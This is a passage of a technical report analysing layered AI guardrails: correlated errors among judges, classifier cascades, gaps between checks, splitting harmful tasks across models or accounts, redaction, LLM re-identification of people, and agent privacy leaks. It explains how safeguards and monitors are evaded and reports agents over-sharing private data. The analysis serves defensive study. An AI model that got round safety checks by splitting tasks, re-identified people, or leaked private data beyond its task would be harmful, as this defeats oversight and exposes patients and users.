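| Two LLM judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge missed actions almost independently. The two judges jointly missed nearly five times as many actions as they would have if their misses were independent, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.43. Yang converts each joint miss rate into the number of independent layers that would produce it by dividing the logarithm of the joint rate by the logarithm of the geometric mean miss rate. By this measure, the two judges are equivalent to about 1.3 independent layers, and the rules with the judge to about 2.1.

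The result favours mixing kinds of check, but a check that errs independently of the others can still be too weak to rely on. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three sets of actions and patched them after seeing another. On the third set, which covered cloud computing and similar work, the rules missed 52.9% of the actions they should have blocked.

A check may also score better on its own without helping the chain catch more. When Yang added rules for cloud systems, the rule layer's own miss rate fell by a fifth, but the new rules caught only actions that a set of three judges already caught. The useful number for a buyer is how many of the existing chain's misses a new check would catch, which suppliers can't know without testing the check on the buyer's chain.

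Choosing a second judge from a different company helps less than one might expect. Yang found no advantage in mixing vendors among pairs with reliable records of which model had answered. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge whether factual claims were true, reading the verdicts from the models' internal states. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. That share rose from 8.4% to 8.9% when the internal states were read another way. The effect is weak because roughly half of the joint errors came from the formula's product term, which depends on each model's error rate and not on ρ.

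Large panels of judges also make correlated errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. For k judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent votes is about k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ), so nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 provide about 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. A case that all nine judges get wrong passes both a panel that votes and a chain in which any check can block.

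Researchers disagree about why the errors coincide. Some cases may be hard for every safeguard. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around a small open model from 2023. Among the six weaker ones, 71% of the association between failures disappeared once they allowed for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request. Yang estimates the share due to difficulty at 32% to 62%, depending on how difficulty is measured.

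Checks can also be built with the same blind spot. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Telugu written in Latin letters, which input and output classifiers may both be unable to parse. Detectors of sensitive data have similar gaps. In *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), all nine scanners missed the same 27 of the 194 passwords and access keys exposed in a set of web applications, so running them together would still have missed 13.9%.

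Evidence is mixed on how much guardrails' false alarms overlap. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested five models on security logs. They raised 37 distinct false alarms, only one of which came from more than one model. If guardrails behave the same way, a chain's false alarms add up even though its misses overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed found more overlap in false alarms when they tested seven safeguards one at a time. In their set of harmless prompts, 60% were refused by at least one safeguard, compared with the 81% expected if the refusals were independent.

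None of Yang's test cases came from someone studying the checks. In *DefenseComposer* (2026), guardrail stacks let through at most 0.4% of a fixed set of attacks, but 8% to 11% of attacks designed for the entire stack.

### Cheap checks first, costly checks when needed

A two-stage design, or cascade, runs a check that uses little compute on every request and sends only suspicious requests to a second check that uses more. If the first check uses c₁ compute per request, the second uses c₂, and the first escalates a share e of requests, the average compute per request is c₁ + e·c₂.

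In January 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described two such cascades that screen for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first classifier in the earlier cascade used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. The cascade therefore used 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times as much compute as running the second classifier on all traffic. The first stage accounted for 77% of that compute, so escalating fewer cases would have saved little.

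The later cascade replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a weighted sum of numbers that the protected model already computes as it writes. The probe adds almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so average compute falls to roughly 0.055, about an eighth of 0.43. This matches the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

| Anthropic's system | Relative computing cost | Serious failures per 1,000 test attempts | Live traffic refused |
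|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade with a small classifier first | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe first | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are well supported, but the failure rates in the lower three rows are based on two, five and one serious failures, so they don't show that the probe made the system safer. The refusal rates are all far below the increase of 0.38 percentage points reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's paper on the first version of the system.

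Refusals are rare because a flag from the first stage only leads to a closer look. With 5.5% escalated and 0.05% refused, about one escalated exchange in 110 ends in a refusal. The cascade follows the last rule in the table of combinations, under which every check has to object before the system blocks. It therefore has that rule's weakness too, since a harmful request that the first stage passes never reaches the second:

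recall of the cascade = r₁ × r₂

Here r₁ is the first stage's recall and r₂ is the share of the escalated harmful requests that the second stage catches. The service from the previous section receives 100 harmful requests in a million. If the first stage catches 90 and the second catches 95% of those, the cascade stops about 86. A perfect second stage would raise that only to 90. Developers therefore set the first threshold low. In the earlier cascade, Cunningham and colleagues set it low enough to flag the vast majority of examples from internal attack tests. At an escalation rate of 5.5%, the service would send 55,000 exchanges to the second stage to find fewer than 100 harmful ones.

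A low threshold helps only if the first stage gives at least a slightly raised risk score to what it would otherwise miss. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) found that this often isn't the case for detectors of prompt injection, which is text in a document or web page that a model wrongly follows as an instruction. The detectors rated the attacks they missed as almost certainly safe, so a cascade that escalated only doubtful cases would not have sent those attacks to a second check.

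However, the stage that takes less compute isn't always the weaker one. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, built a small classifier that reads the internal state of a large model from their company, Reflection AI, at every token. With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless records, it caught 93.1% of harmful passages, compared with 72.7% for a separate language model, Kimi K3, reading the text. The classifier reduced output speed by 0.6% when it ran on an additional processor. Its training on more than a million labelled passages probably explains part of its lead. Cunningham and colleagues also found that two external classifiers' scores agreed with each other more than a probe's scores agreed with an external classifier's. This makes a probe useful alongside a text classifier, and for escalated exchanges Anthropic's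 later cascade combines both scores instead of relying on the second alone.

### Gaps between components

Even accurate and independent checks fail if the harmful or private material never passes in front of them in a form they can judge.

A guardrail can miss a problem when it checks only part of the relevant text. Anthropic's older system checked the request and the answer separately, and testers found harmful exchanges in which each half looked harmless on its own. A classifier that checks the answer together with the request cut the rate of serious failures by about half, but cost 50% more. The clinic's input guardrail has a similar limitation. It checks the patient's message, but the coordinator also uses the medical record, so an instruction hidden in the record would reach the coordinator unchecked.

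Chained guardrails can also fail when something changes after a check, which software engineers call a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. A guardrail might approve a message containing only a policy number and a date, after which a formatting step attaches "patient context" from shared memory. The approval was correct when given, but it doesn't cover the added context that the insurance agent receives. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studied such flaws in agents and recommends, among other measures, that agents recheck the current state when they act. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, the combined measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw only from 12% to 8%. For the clinic, the more dependable fix is to put the check after the last step that can alter the message.

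A guardrail can change the text that later guardrails read. Two of the safeguards in Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack change the prompt or the instructions around it. When all seven ran together, they refused 83% of the harmless prompts, including 23 out of 100 that no safeguard had refused alone. With the strongest safeguard removed, 47% of harmful requests got past every one of the other six when each ran separately, but 57% got past the six combined. The harmless prompts deliberately resemble harmful ones and the protected model is old, so the rates are a poor guide to a modern product. The direction of the error is more informative, because estimates from the separate safeguards were too low for both refusals and misses.

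Internal calls may skip the checks, as they do in the clinic's original design, which has guardrails only at the entrance and the exit. Yang's gates are better placed to check these calls because they inspect each proposed action before it runs.

The system also needs a rule for what to do when a guardrail crashes or takes too long. If the guardrail fails open, the request continues unchecked. If it fails closed, the request stops, and outages add up across the chain. With five guardrails that each work 99.9% of the time, independent outages would stop about 0.5% of requests, regardless of their content. The clinic could reasonably fail closed on the check that runs before a medical record leaves and fail open on a filter for rude language.

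Some failures produce no error. *KinyaMed* (2026) describes a medical text classifier whose tokenizer, the software that cuts text into pieces the model can read, is stored in a separate file. If someone copies the model without that file, the classifier still returns well-formed probabilities even though it cannot read the text. A guardrail with the same fault would appear to be working on a dashboard. Testing each guardrail about once an hour with a message it should block would expose the fault.

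Yang found two other silent failures. A supplier answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested, and in 36 of them the only sign was a field naming the model that had replied. One judge returned "review" for 47 of the 560 actions it should have blocked. The judge misses 1.4% of such actions if a person handles those cases and 9.8% if nobody does, so counting unreviewed referrals as successes makes a chain look much safer than it is.

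A working check can also hide the absence of another. In *Which Defense Closes Which Threat?* (2026), a limit on requests per second cut off a test before sensitive information could leak, so the limit appeared to prevent the leak. A developer who later raised the limit to serve more customers would allow the leak without changing anything labelled as a privacy safeguard.

### Acceptable answers with a harmful sum

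In every failure so far, a component passed something that a better check in the right place would have stopped. But a system can also cause harm even when each model gives only answers its rules allow.

*Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed early on how a harmful project can be split between models. Such a project often contains difficult work that is harmless in itself and easy work that is plainly harmful. A capable model will help with the difficult part, and a weaker model that refuses less often can do the rest. On a set of programming tasks with a harmful purpose, one such pair succeeded 43% of the time, while neither model succeeded more than about 3% of the time alone. The models are several generations old and another language model judged the results, but the argument doesn't depend on those details, because the capable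 model never wrote anything that a guardrail on its output should have blocked. Testing each model separately would have found both acceptable, because the capable model refuses harmful requests and the weaker one lacks the skill to do the difficult work.

In a composed system, the coordinator already divides tasks among models and tools, so a harmful task can be split into innocent-looking parts inside a single product. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that spreading the parts over different tools and outside agents can hide the wider purpose from each of them. The benchmark credits only flags that fall within a defined window, because flagging the first innocent-looking part means accusing someone without evidence, and waiting for the last part is too late. Operators of composed systems have an advantage because they know which parts belong to the same task and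 can give a monitor all of them together.

Across separate conversations, the service has to reconstruct that link. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three detectors on 336 simulated user histories.

| Detector | What it judges | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | Each conversation alone | 44.6% | 96.2% |
| Compressed history | The 20 most suspicious messages from all conversations | 72.0% | 94.5% |
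| Magnet | A running list of what the user has obtained | 75.0% | about 95% |

Magnet uses expert-written lists of the components that a given kind of harm requires. After each conversation, a language model marks which components the assistant's replies supplied. The software merges each user's marks across conversations and raises a flag once they cover enough of any list. Repeating a request adds no new marks, so a user can't push out earlier evidence by flooding the history, as can happen with the compressed version.

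Most of the gain comes from looking across conversations at all; Magnet adds a modest three points of recall over compressed history. As with single guardrails, its precision would fall sharply in a real service, where harmful histories are rare. It recognises a harm only if somebody has written a list for it and the person keeps to one account. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) likewise found that monitoring across conversations helps but that split requests often still evade it.

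Once a person uses several accounts that the service can't connect, better classification stops helping. Suppose three accounts each ask for one component of a task. They may belong to three strangers with ordinary purposes, or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. If the service sees the same records in both situations, any rule it follows will treat them alike. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this and quantifies its consequences. As a simple illustration, suppose a task needs four answers and the service, unable to tell who is asking, blocks 1% of such requests at random. All four get through 96% of the time, and a person whose request fails can try again.

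Defenders have an advantage when ordinary users return under recognisable accounts and misusers arrive under new ones, because account age then separates the two groups. Sun and colleagues show that this advantage disappears when misusers can retry and learn from what the service allows. They tested ten policies on 91 tasks, with 11,393 harmless requests for the same kinds of help, and allowed each policy to block at most 1% of those requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded these limits or failed to stop the misuse. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, misuse succeeded on the first attempt at least 99% of the time.

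The same reasoning applies when the requests go to different companies, as in Jones and colleagues' example, because neither company sees the other's records. Sun and colleagues conclude that a service needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable links between identities, a barrier to creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers. A clinic can reliably link its own patients' identities by requiring them to log in. To do the same, a public chatbot would have to require identification from everyone, including the people with the strongest reasons to ask a medical question anonymously.

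## Removing personal data before passing text on

A guardrail that rewrites messages must first detect the personal data in them, and the text that remains after rewriting can still identify a person.

### Five ways to change a message

In the clinic, the coordinator might send the insurance agent this message: "Anna Weber, born 14 March 1958, policy KX-40917, needs a knee follow-up on 9 June. She had depression in 2019. Does her policy cover the visit?" In this example, the insurance agent runs on a model the clinic rents from another company.

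| Method | What the recipient sees | What it can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | "Needs a knee follow-up. Had depression. Does the policy cover the visit?" | Explain cover for knee visits in general |
| Label | "[NAME], born [DATE 1], policy [NUMBER], needs a knee follow-up on [DATE 2]. She had depression in [YEAR]. Does her policy cover the visit?" | Draft a query with gaps for the clinic's software to fill |
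| Consistent pseudonym | "Clara Moser, born 2 May 1957, policy PT-66302, needs a knee follow-up on 12 June. She had depression in 2018. Does her policy cover the visit?" | Draft a complete query and recognise the same patient in later messages |
| Generalisation | "A woman in her sixties needs a knee follow-up in June. She has had depression. Would a policy cover the visit?" | Apply rules that depend on age, but not look up a policy |
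| Rewriting by a local model | "Write a question asking an insurer whether a policy covers a follow-up visit for a knee complaint." | Supply the wording, to which the clinic adds the details |

The first four methods leave the depression diagnosis in the text because they target identifiers, and a diagnosis isn't one. When the clinic uses pseudonyms, its software keeps a list of real and substitute values, and it has to restore the real policy number before the query reaches the insurer. If the agent copied the diagnosis into the query, the insurer receives it with the patient's real name attached.

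Text whose personal data can be restored also remains subject to data protection law. *RAT-Bench* (Krčo, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that the GDPR exempts anonymous data but covers pseudonymous data, meaning data without direct identifiers such as names and phone numbers.

A pseudonym is consistent if the same patient gets the same substitute every time, so a reader can follow one person through several notes. Software can ensure this by computing each substitute from the real value and a secret key. *TIDE 2.0* (2026), which describes such a system for clinical notes, found few open tools whose substitutes are both realistic and consistent across a patient's notes. The drawback is that a recipient who sees ten messages about "Clara Moser" can combine their details.

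Realistic substitutes may also be harder to undo than labels, because labels show an attacker exactly where data was removed. In a trial of 100 queries, *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that a language model recovered 1.53% of the values replaced by labels and none of those replaced by realistic substitutes. Both rates are low, and the trial is too small to show which method is better.

### How software finds names and identifiers

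The pattern rules described earlier work for policy numbers and email addresses, which have a fixed format. Because names have no fixed format, many tools add a dictionary of names or a tagger, which is a model trained to label each token in a text. Microsoft's Presidio, a widely used open-source tool, combines patterns with a tagger.

In April, OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a tagger small enough to run on a laptop. For each token, it computes the probability of each of 33 labels. One label means "not personal". The other 32 cover eight categories, such as names, addresses and account numbers, with four labels per category to mark whether the token begins, continues, ends or is the whole item. In the clinic's message, "Anna" should get the label for the beginning of a name and "Weber" the one for the end. The software then picks the most probable valid sequence of labels, so a name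 can't end before it begins. None of the eight categories covers health, so the filter would leave the mention of depression in the message even if it made no mistakes.

A general language model can search for any category its instructions describe, including diagnoses. It returns a list of phrases, which ordinary software then finds and replaces in the text. This takes more computing power than using a tagger. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) also points out that the strongest models run on other companies' servers, and that data agreements often forbid hospitals to send notes there. A clinic that used such a model for redaction would be disclosing the personal data to the company running the server.

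### Accuracy across languages and documents

On a large artificial test set in six European languages, OpenAI's filter had a recall of 98.0% and a precision of 94.0%. On a second test set, of medical consultations and legal questions, recall fell to 79.5% and precision to 41.4%. Part of the drop in precision comes from the second set's rules, which count only the writer's own details as personal. After OpenAI trained the filter further on a tenth of that set's training examples, recall and precision both reached 96%.

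The filter relies heavily on context. In short English test sentences, recall was 86.3% when a phrase such as "my landline number" came before the item and 58.4% when the item stood alone, as it might in a form or log. In languages outside the main test set, recall ranged from 93.1% for Portuguese to 80.1% for Hausa.

*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) compares five detectors on 1,000 artificial records in 25 languages, with 51 types of personal data. The data types it classes as most sensitive include health, religion, criminal offences and dates of birth.

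| Detector | Kind | F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidio | Patterns and a tagger | 19.5% | 7% |
| GLiNER | Tagger that accepts new categories | 32.0% | 42% |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | Tagger with eight categories | 51.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | Language model | 59.7% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Language model | 63.6% | 77% |

Presidio found only 2% of partial identifiers, such as an initial with a surname or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%. The test favours detectors with broad categories, and Vats and colleagues warn that artificial text may state religion or illness more plainly than people do. Even so, the best detector missed almost a quarter of the data that could do the most harm.

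Language models don't always detect the most personal data. *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) reports a recall of 60.5% for a system that combines methods, 43.7% for GPT-4o alone and 36.2% for taggers. In Polish, the taggers' F1 was only 26%. Older methods can also outperform newer ones on unfamiliar documents. In *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors*, a tagger trained on one collection of clinical records found 39% of the names in a set of nursing notes, while dictionary tools found 97%.

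Recall measured per identifier overstates how well a tool protects whole records. If a detector catches 95% of identifiers and its misses are independent, about 40% of patient records with ten identifiers would still contain at least one after redaction (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

Hospitals have usually accepted false alarms to avoid missing personal data, reasoning that excess redaction only removes some clinical content. But when physicians reviewed redacted notes for *TIDE 2.0*, most of the false alarms had changed a note's clinical meaning. For instance, a detector that mistakes "Parkinson" for a surname would delete a diagnosis. To account for false alarms, *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares detectors' recall after setting each one to a false-positive rate of 0.1% on real chatbot traffic.

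### Why text without names can identify someone

Details that many people share can together fit only one of them. If the details are independent, the number of people who match is roughly

N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ

where N is the population and each p is the share of people who have that detail. Take a town of 40,000 where half the residents are women, one in 80 is 68 years old and one in 100 has a knee follow-up this month. About 2.5 people would match "a woman of 68 with a knee follow-up". The date of the visit would probably single out one.

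Latanya Sweeney estimated in 2000 that the combination of postcode, gender and date of birth is unique for 87% of Americans. Medical details narrow down who someone is faster because many are rare. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives the example of children with cancer, where a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a date of treatment can identify a child even after every standard identifier has been removed.

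Removing personal details from a message can defeat its purpose. In an example from *Reversibility-Verified De-identification for Cloud-Local LLM Inference* (2026), a 67-year-old asks for advice on exercise, mentioning daily aspirin and a stent fitted three months ago at a named hospital. Together these details identify the patient, but the model can't give useful advice if all of them are removed.

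### Re-identification by language models

Krčo and colleagues measured how much risk remains after redaction. They drew profiles from US census data, had a language model write each one into a medical appointment, a meeting or a chatbot conversation, and ran 12 redaction tools on the results. They then used GPT-4.1 as the attacker, giving it only the redacted text and telling it which kinds of detail to look for. An attack succeeded if it recovered a direct identifier, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than five people.

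| Redaction tool | Details stated plainly | Details in unusual forms | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 with a redaction prompt from Anthropic | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| Average of 12 tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

These are estimates of how many people fit the recovered details, and the attacker never had to find anyone. Krčo and colleagues also chose profiles that were easy to single out, so the reduction from 100% to 44% is more informative than the 44% alone. Redaction had almost no effect on average when the text only implied the details. Azure had the lowest average rate for stated details, but it also often deleted harmless text. After redaction with Presidio, attacks succeeded on 48% of English texts, but on 88% of Spanish texts and 86% of Chinese texts.

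One method did much better under favourable conditions. Over several rounds, it lets a simulated attacker guess at the text, then rewrites whatever gave the answer away. When Krčo and colleagues told it exactly which details to protect, attacks succeeded on 2% of texts with plainly stated details, compared with 56% when it used Presidio's general list. The clinic would therefore have to decide in advance which facts about a patient are identifying, and this is hard to foresee in free text.

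*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested whether language models with web access could identify speakers in interviews after the names were removed. The 822 interviews were artificial, built from public facts about real people who had identified themselves on Reddit. The five best of 15 model configurations identified the speaker in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Without search, three models still identified the speaker in 15% to 28% of them from what they had learned in training.

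To test redaction, Wen and Li took 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved and ran 12 configurations on altered versions.

| Change to the interview | Average success |
|---|---|
| None | 75.1% |
| Presidio masks names of people, places and organisations | 62.0% |
| Presidio, then a paraphrase | 45.9% |
| A specially trained model picks passages to remove | 35.1% |
| False details replace true ones | 34.2% |

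After Presidio had processed the interviews, at least one configuration still succeeded on 85.3% of them. The tool changed only 0.42% of the characters, because a job, a project and a span of years can identify someone without including a name to mask. Using false details worked better, though some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors. This method also makes the text inaccurate, which a clinic can't accept in a message about treatment.

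In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. They removed direct identifiers from summaries of the users' posts and gave the summaries to agents with web search. The agents correctly identified 226 users (67%), and 90% of the names they gave were right. The agents also identified 9 of the 33 scientists who discussed past research in interviews that Anthropic had redacted and published, although Lermen and colleagues had to judge those matches by hand.

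All these web attacks depend on the person having left a public trail that matches the text. Lermen and colleagues say their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. Wen and Li also examined all 1,250 interviews in Anthropic's collection, most of them with people in ordinary jobs, and found matches for 43, or 3.4%, but had no answer key to confirm them. Few patients post about their knee appointments online, so a stranger with a search engine would probably identify an even smaller share of people from the clinic's messages. An insurer would identify far more, since it holds dates of birth and past claims.

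### What redaction costs in usefulness

How much redaction worsens the results depends on whether the task uses the removed information. Sorting messages by department doesn't require names, but writing a job application requires the employer's name. This may explain why studies disagree. *Redakto* (Saha, Röhr and Bießmann, 2026) found that redacted legal and medical texts scored about as well as the originals on the tasks it tested. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) found a clear loss in quality on 237 real chatbot requests, many of them about applications, emails and company finances. A language model judged GPT-4o-mini's answers to be at least as good as the ones users had originally received for 88.2% of the unredacted requests and 77.2% of the redacted ones.

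PAPILLON tries to recover the loss by pairing a small model on the user's own machine with a larger remote one:

1. The local model writes a new request that leaves out the private details.
2. The remote model answers it.
3. The local model combines that answer with the original request to produce the final reply.

An application to a named company becomes a request for a formal email to a human resources department. With Llama 3.1 8B as the local model, 85.5% of replies met the standard, and 7.5% of the private details reached the remote model.

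In the same study, Llama 3.1 8B met the standard for 81.5% of requests when it answered alone and sent nothing to the remote model. That was better than the remote model did with redacted text, and only four points, or about ten requests, below PAPILLON. Such a small lead is uncertain because people agreed with the judge's verdicts only 65% to 71% of the time.

Two years later, Ryu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *P2Skill*, ran a similar comparison on 600 real requests, with GPT-4o as the remote model. Their own system splits a request into parts, answers some locally, and paraphrases any part with personal data before sending it out. These are the results with a small version of Google's Gemma 4 as the local model, for the methods that use one:

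| Method | Replies at least as good as GPT-4o's | Identifiers sent out |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio labels | 52.8% | 46.4% |
| Presidio and GLiNER labels | 45.2% | 22.8% |
| PAPILLON | 87.0% | 78.8% |
| P2Skill | 69.0% | 15.6% |
| Local model alone | 87.7% | 0% |

The local model alone was best on both measures. PAPILLON's leakage was ten times what Li and colleagues had reported, which shows how much such a system depends on the local model and its prompt. A simpler version of P2Skill kept any request with personal data on the device and sent the others unchanged. It had a better combined score for privacy and quality than the full system on two of three local models. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) likewise suggests that a local model could consult the remote one more selectively.

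The comparison leaves out the cases where a remote model should help most, because Ryu and colleagues didn't select requests that were too hard for the local model. GPT-4o is also old, so a current model would probably widen the gap. On harder tasks in which agents use tools, *PAAC* (2026) reports matching the accuracy of the strongest remote agent while leaking up to ten times less than PAPILLON and another paired system.

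*Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes a different approach, in which the remote model supplies a method without seeing the private values or the real purpose. To work out a patient's share of a bill, the clinic's local model could ask the remote model how to split a shop invoice with a fixed charge and a percentage, then apply the formula to the patient's figures itself. This suits calculations and procedures better than advice that depends on the patient's circumstances. For routine questions about appointments and cover, the evidence supports handling them entirely on the clinic's own model.

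### Partial removal and bulk exposure

Defenders of redaction reply that it doesn't have to be perfect. Most people who obtain a stolen log won't investigate each patient, and a log with most identifiers removed is worth less to them. OpenAI makes a modest version of this claim, describing its filter as an aid to data minimisation and not a guarantee of anonymity.

Presidio and GLiNER together removed about 77% of the identifiers in Ryu and colleagues' test. At that rate, a thief who wanted policy numbers to sell would get roughly a quarter as many from the redacted log as from the original.

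The reply is much weaker against someone who wants to identify the patients, because it assumes that investigating each one is expensive. Lermen and colleagues' agents cost $1 to $4 per profile. Even at the 3.4% success rate from Anthropic's interviews, that would come to roughly $30 to $120 for each person identified. This estimate is crude, since it combines two studies with different attackers, but a blackmailer or a data broker could easily afford that amount. In Wen and Li's test, masking with Presidio lowered average success from 75.1% to 62.0%, which would raise the cost of each identification by only about a fifth. Removing well-chosen passages would roughly double the cost.

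Attackers can also discard their weaker guesses. Wen and Li found that in the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the names that the model gave with high confidence were correct. An attacker with a large log could therefore skip the patients who are hard to identify and be fairly sure of the others.

The clinic should still strip policy numbers and Social Security numbers from its logs, because this takes little effort and thwarts the most common kind of thief. But it wouldn't stop the insurer from recognising a woman of 68 with a knee follow-up on 9 June. To keep her depression from the insurer, the coordinator has to leave the sentence about it out of the message. That is a decision about what each component may receive, and it doesn't depend on detecting names.

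## Leaks in messages, memory and tool calls

Whenever an agent writes a message, a memory note or a tool call, it has to choose which personal data to include. In tests, agents often include far more than the recipient needs, even when nobody is attacking them.

### Why agents over-share

When the clinic's coordinator asks the insurance agent about cover, it can copy everything it has read about the patient into the message. To leave out the diagnosis of depression, it would first have to work out what the insurance agent needs, and the booking may fail if it guesses wrong. Sending everything avoids that risk, but the insurance agent then has the diagnosis too, and may send it to the insurer, save it in shared memory or write it to a log.

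Common frameworks for building agents do little to prevent this. In the four that El Yagoubi and colleagues examined, CrewAI's messages between agents carried the full task context, LangChain passed the full context to tools, MetaGPT made messages visible to every agent, and AutoGPT let any step read any data in memory.

Training may make leaks more likely. Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues (2025) suggest in *CIMemories* that developers train models to be as helpful as possible, which a model can achieve by sharing everything it has. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that a model fine-tuned for helpfulness may volunteer sensitive memories where they are irrelevant, such as mentioning an inheritance dispute in a visa application. In *Loose Lips* (2026), a study of dialogues between agents, models that completed more of the task also tended to leak more. The Llama models scored lowest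 on both task completion and leakage.

Requests for confirmation are especially likely to cause a leak. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, sorted the turns in long agent conversations by purpose. Agents disclosed the protected value in 25.9% of turns that asked for confirmation, but in at most 2.7% of turns with any other purpose, such as handing over a task or dealing with an error. A request like "please confirm the patient's details" can easily lead an agent to repeat them.

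### How AgentLeak measures leaks

In February 2026, El Yagoubi and colleagues published AgentLeak, a benchmark of 1,000 scenarios, with 250 each from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. Each scenario has a task, a file of sensitive fields and a set of allowed fields. The median file has 29 fields, only three of which are allowed. A field is allowed if two specialists, such as healthcare compliance officers, both rate it as probably or definitely required.

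Half of the scenarios have no attacker (level A0). In a quarter, a weak attacker (A1) can tamper with material the agents read, such as a web page. In the remaining quarter, a strong attacker (A2) controls part of the system, such as a tool or one of the agents.

El Yagoubi and colleagues ran every scenario on five models, first with a single agent and then with a coordinator and a worker. After discarding 21 incomplete records, they had 4,979 traces, each covering both runs. A trace counts as leaking if it meets the condition given earlier, with the similarity threshold τ set at 0.72. AgentLeak can record all seven channels, but the main results cover three.

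| Traces with at least one leak | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | (no such channel) | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | (no such channel) | 46.7% |
| Any of the three | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, the final answers leaked less, but the system as a whole leaked more. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the improvement in final answers may come from the two-agent version's more structured instructions, which they didn't test separately. Every leak in shared memory coincided with one in a message or a final answer, so inspecting memory as well would not have identified any more traces with leaks.

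| Model | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

GPT-4o leaked much less often than GPT-4o mini in its final answers but slightly more often in its messages, so comparing only their final answers would be misleading. Of the four fields, healthcare had the highest rate of leaks in messages, at 87.1%.

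### Safeguards that check only the final answer

In a separate test without attackers, El Yagoubi and colleagues added one safeguard at a time.

| Safeguard | Leaks in final answers | Leaks in messages and memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Instruction to protect privacy | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 6% | 30% |
| Output filter | 1% | 31% |

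The output filter left internal leaks at 31% because it did not cover the internal channels. This reflects where developers install filters more than what filters can do. When El Yagoubi and colleagues applied the same kind of redaction to messages and memory, internal leaks fell from 31.5% to 2.4%. The privacy instruction's failure is more surprising, because the instruction went to the model that writes the messages. It cut leaks in final answers by more than half but reduced internal leaks by only two percentage points.

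### Which leaks a detector catches

El Yagoubi and colleagues also compared ways of finding leaks, using 1,000 excerpts from traces.

| Detector | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers and patterns for identifiers | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| LLM judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All three | 93.4% | 4.8% |

Searching only for unique strings planted in the files catches 8% of leaks. Adding patterns for Social Security numbers, card numbers and diagnosis codes raises this to 18%. Most of the remaining 82% are paraphrases, such as a sentence saying that a patient is being treated for diabetes where the file has a diagnosis code.

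El Yagoubi and colleagues report false positive rates that can't all be right. They say adding detectors to the judge reduces false positives from 6.2% to 4.8%, which is impossible if a flag from any detector counts. Elsewhere the paper gives 4.8% for the judge alone. They call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses 7.4% of leaks, but the judge also raises false alarms. An expert who reviewed 100 detected leaks found that 94 were genuine, so the two kinds of error roughly cancel out.

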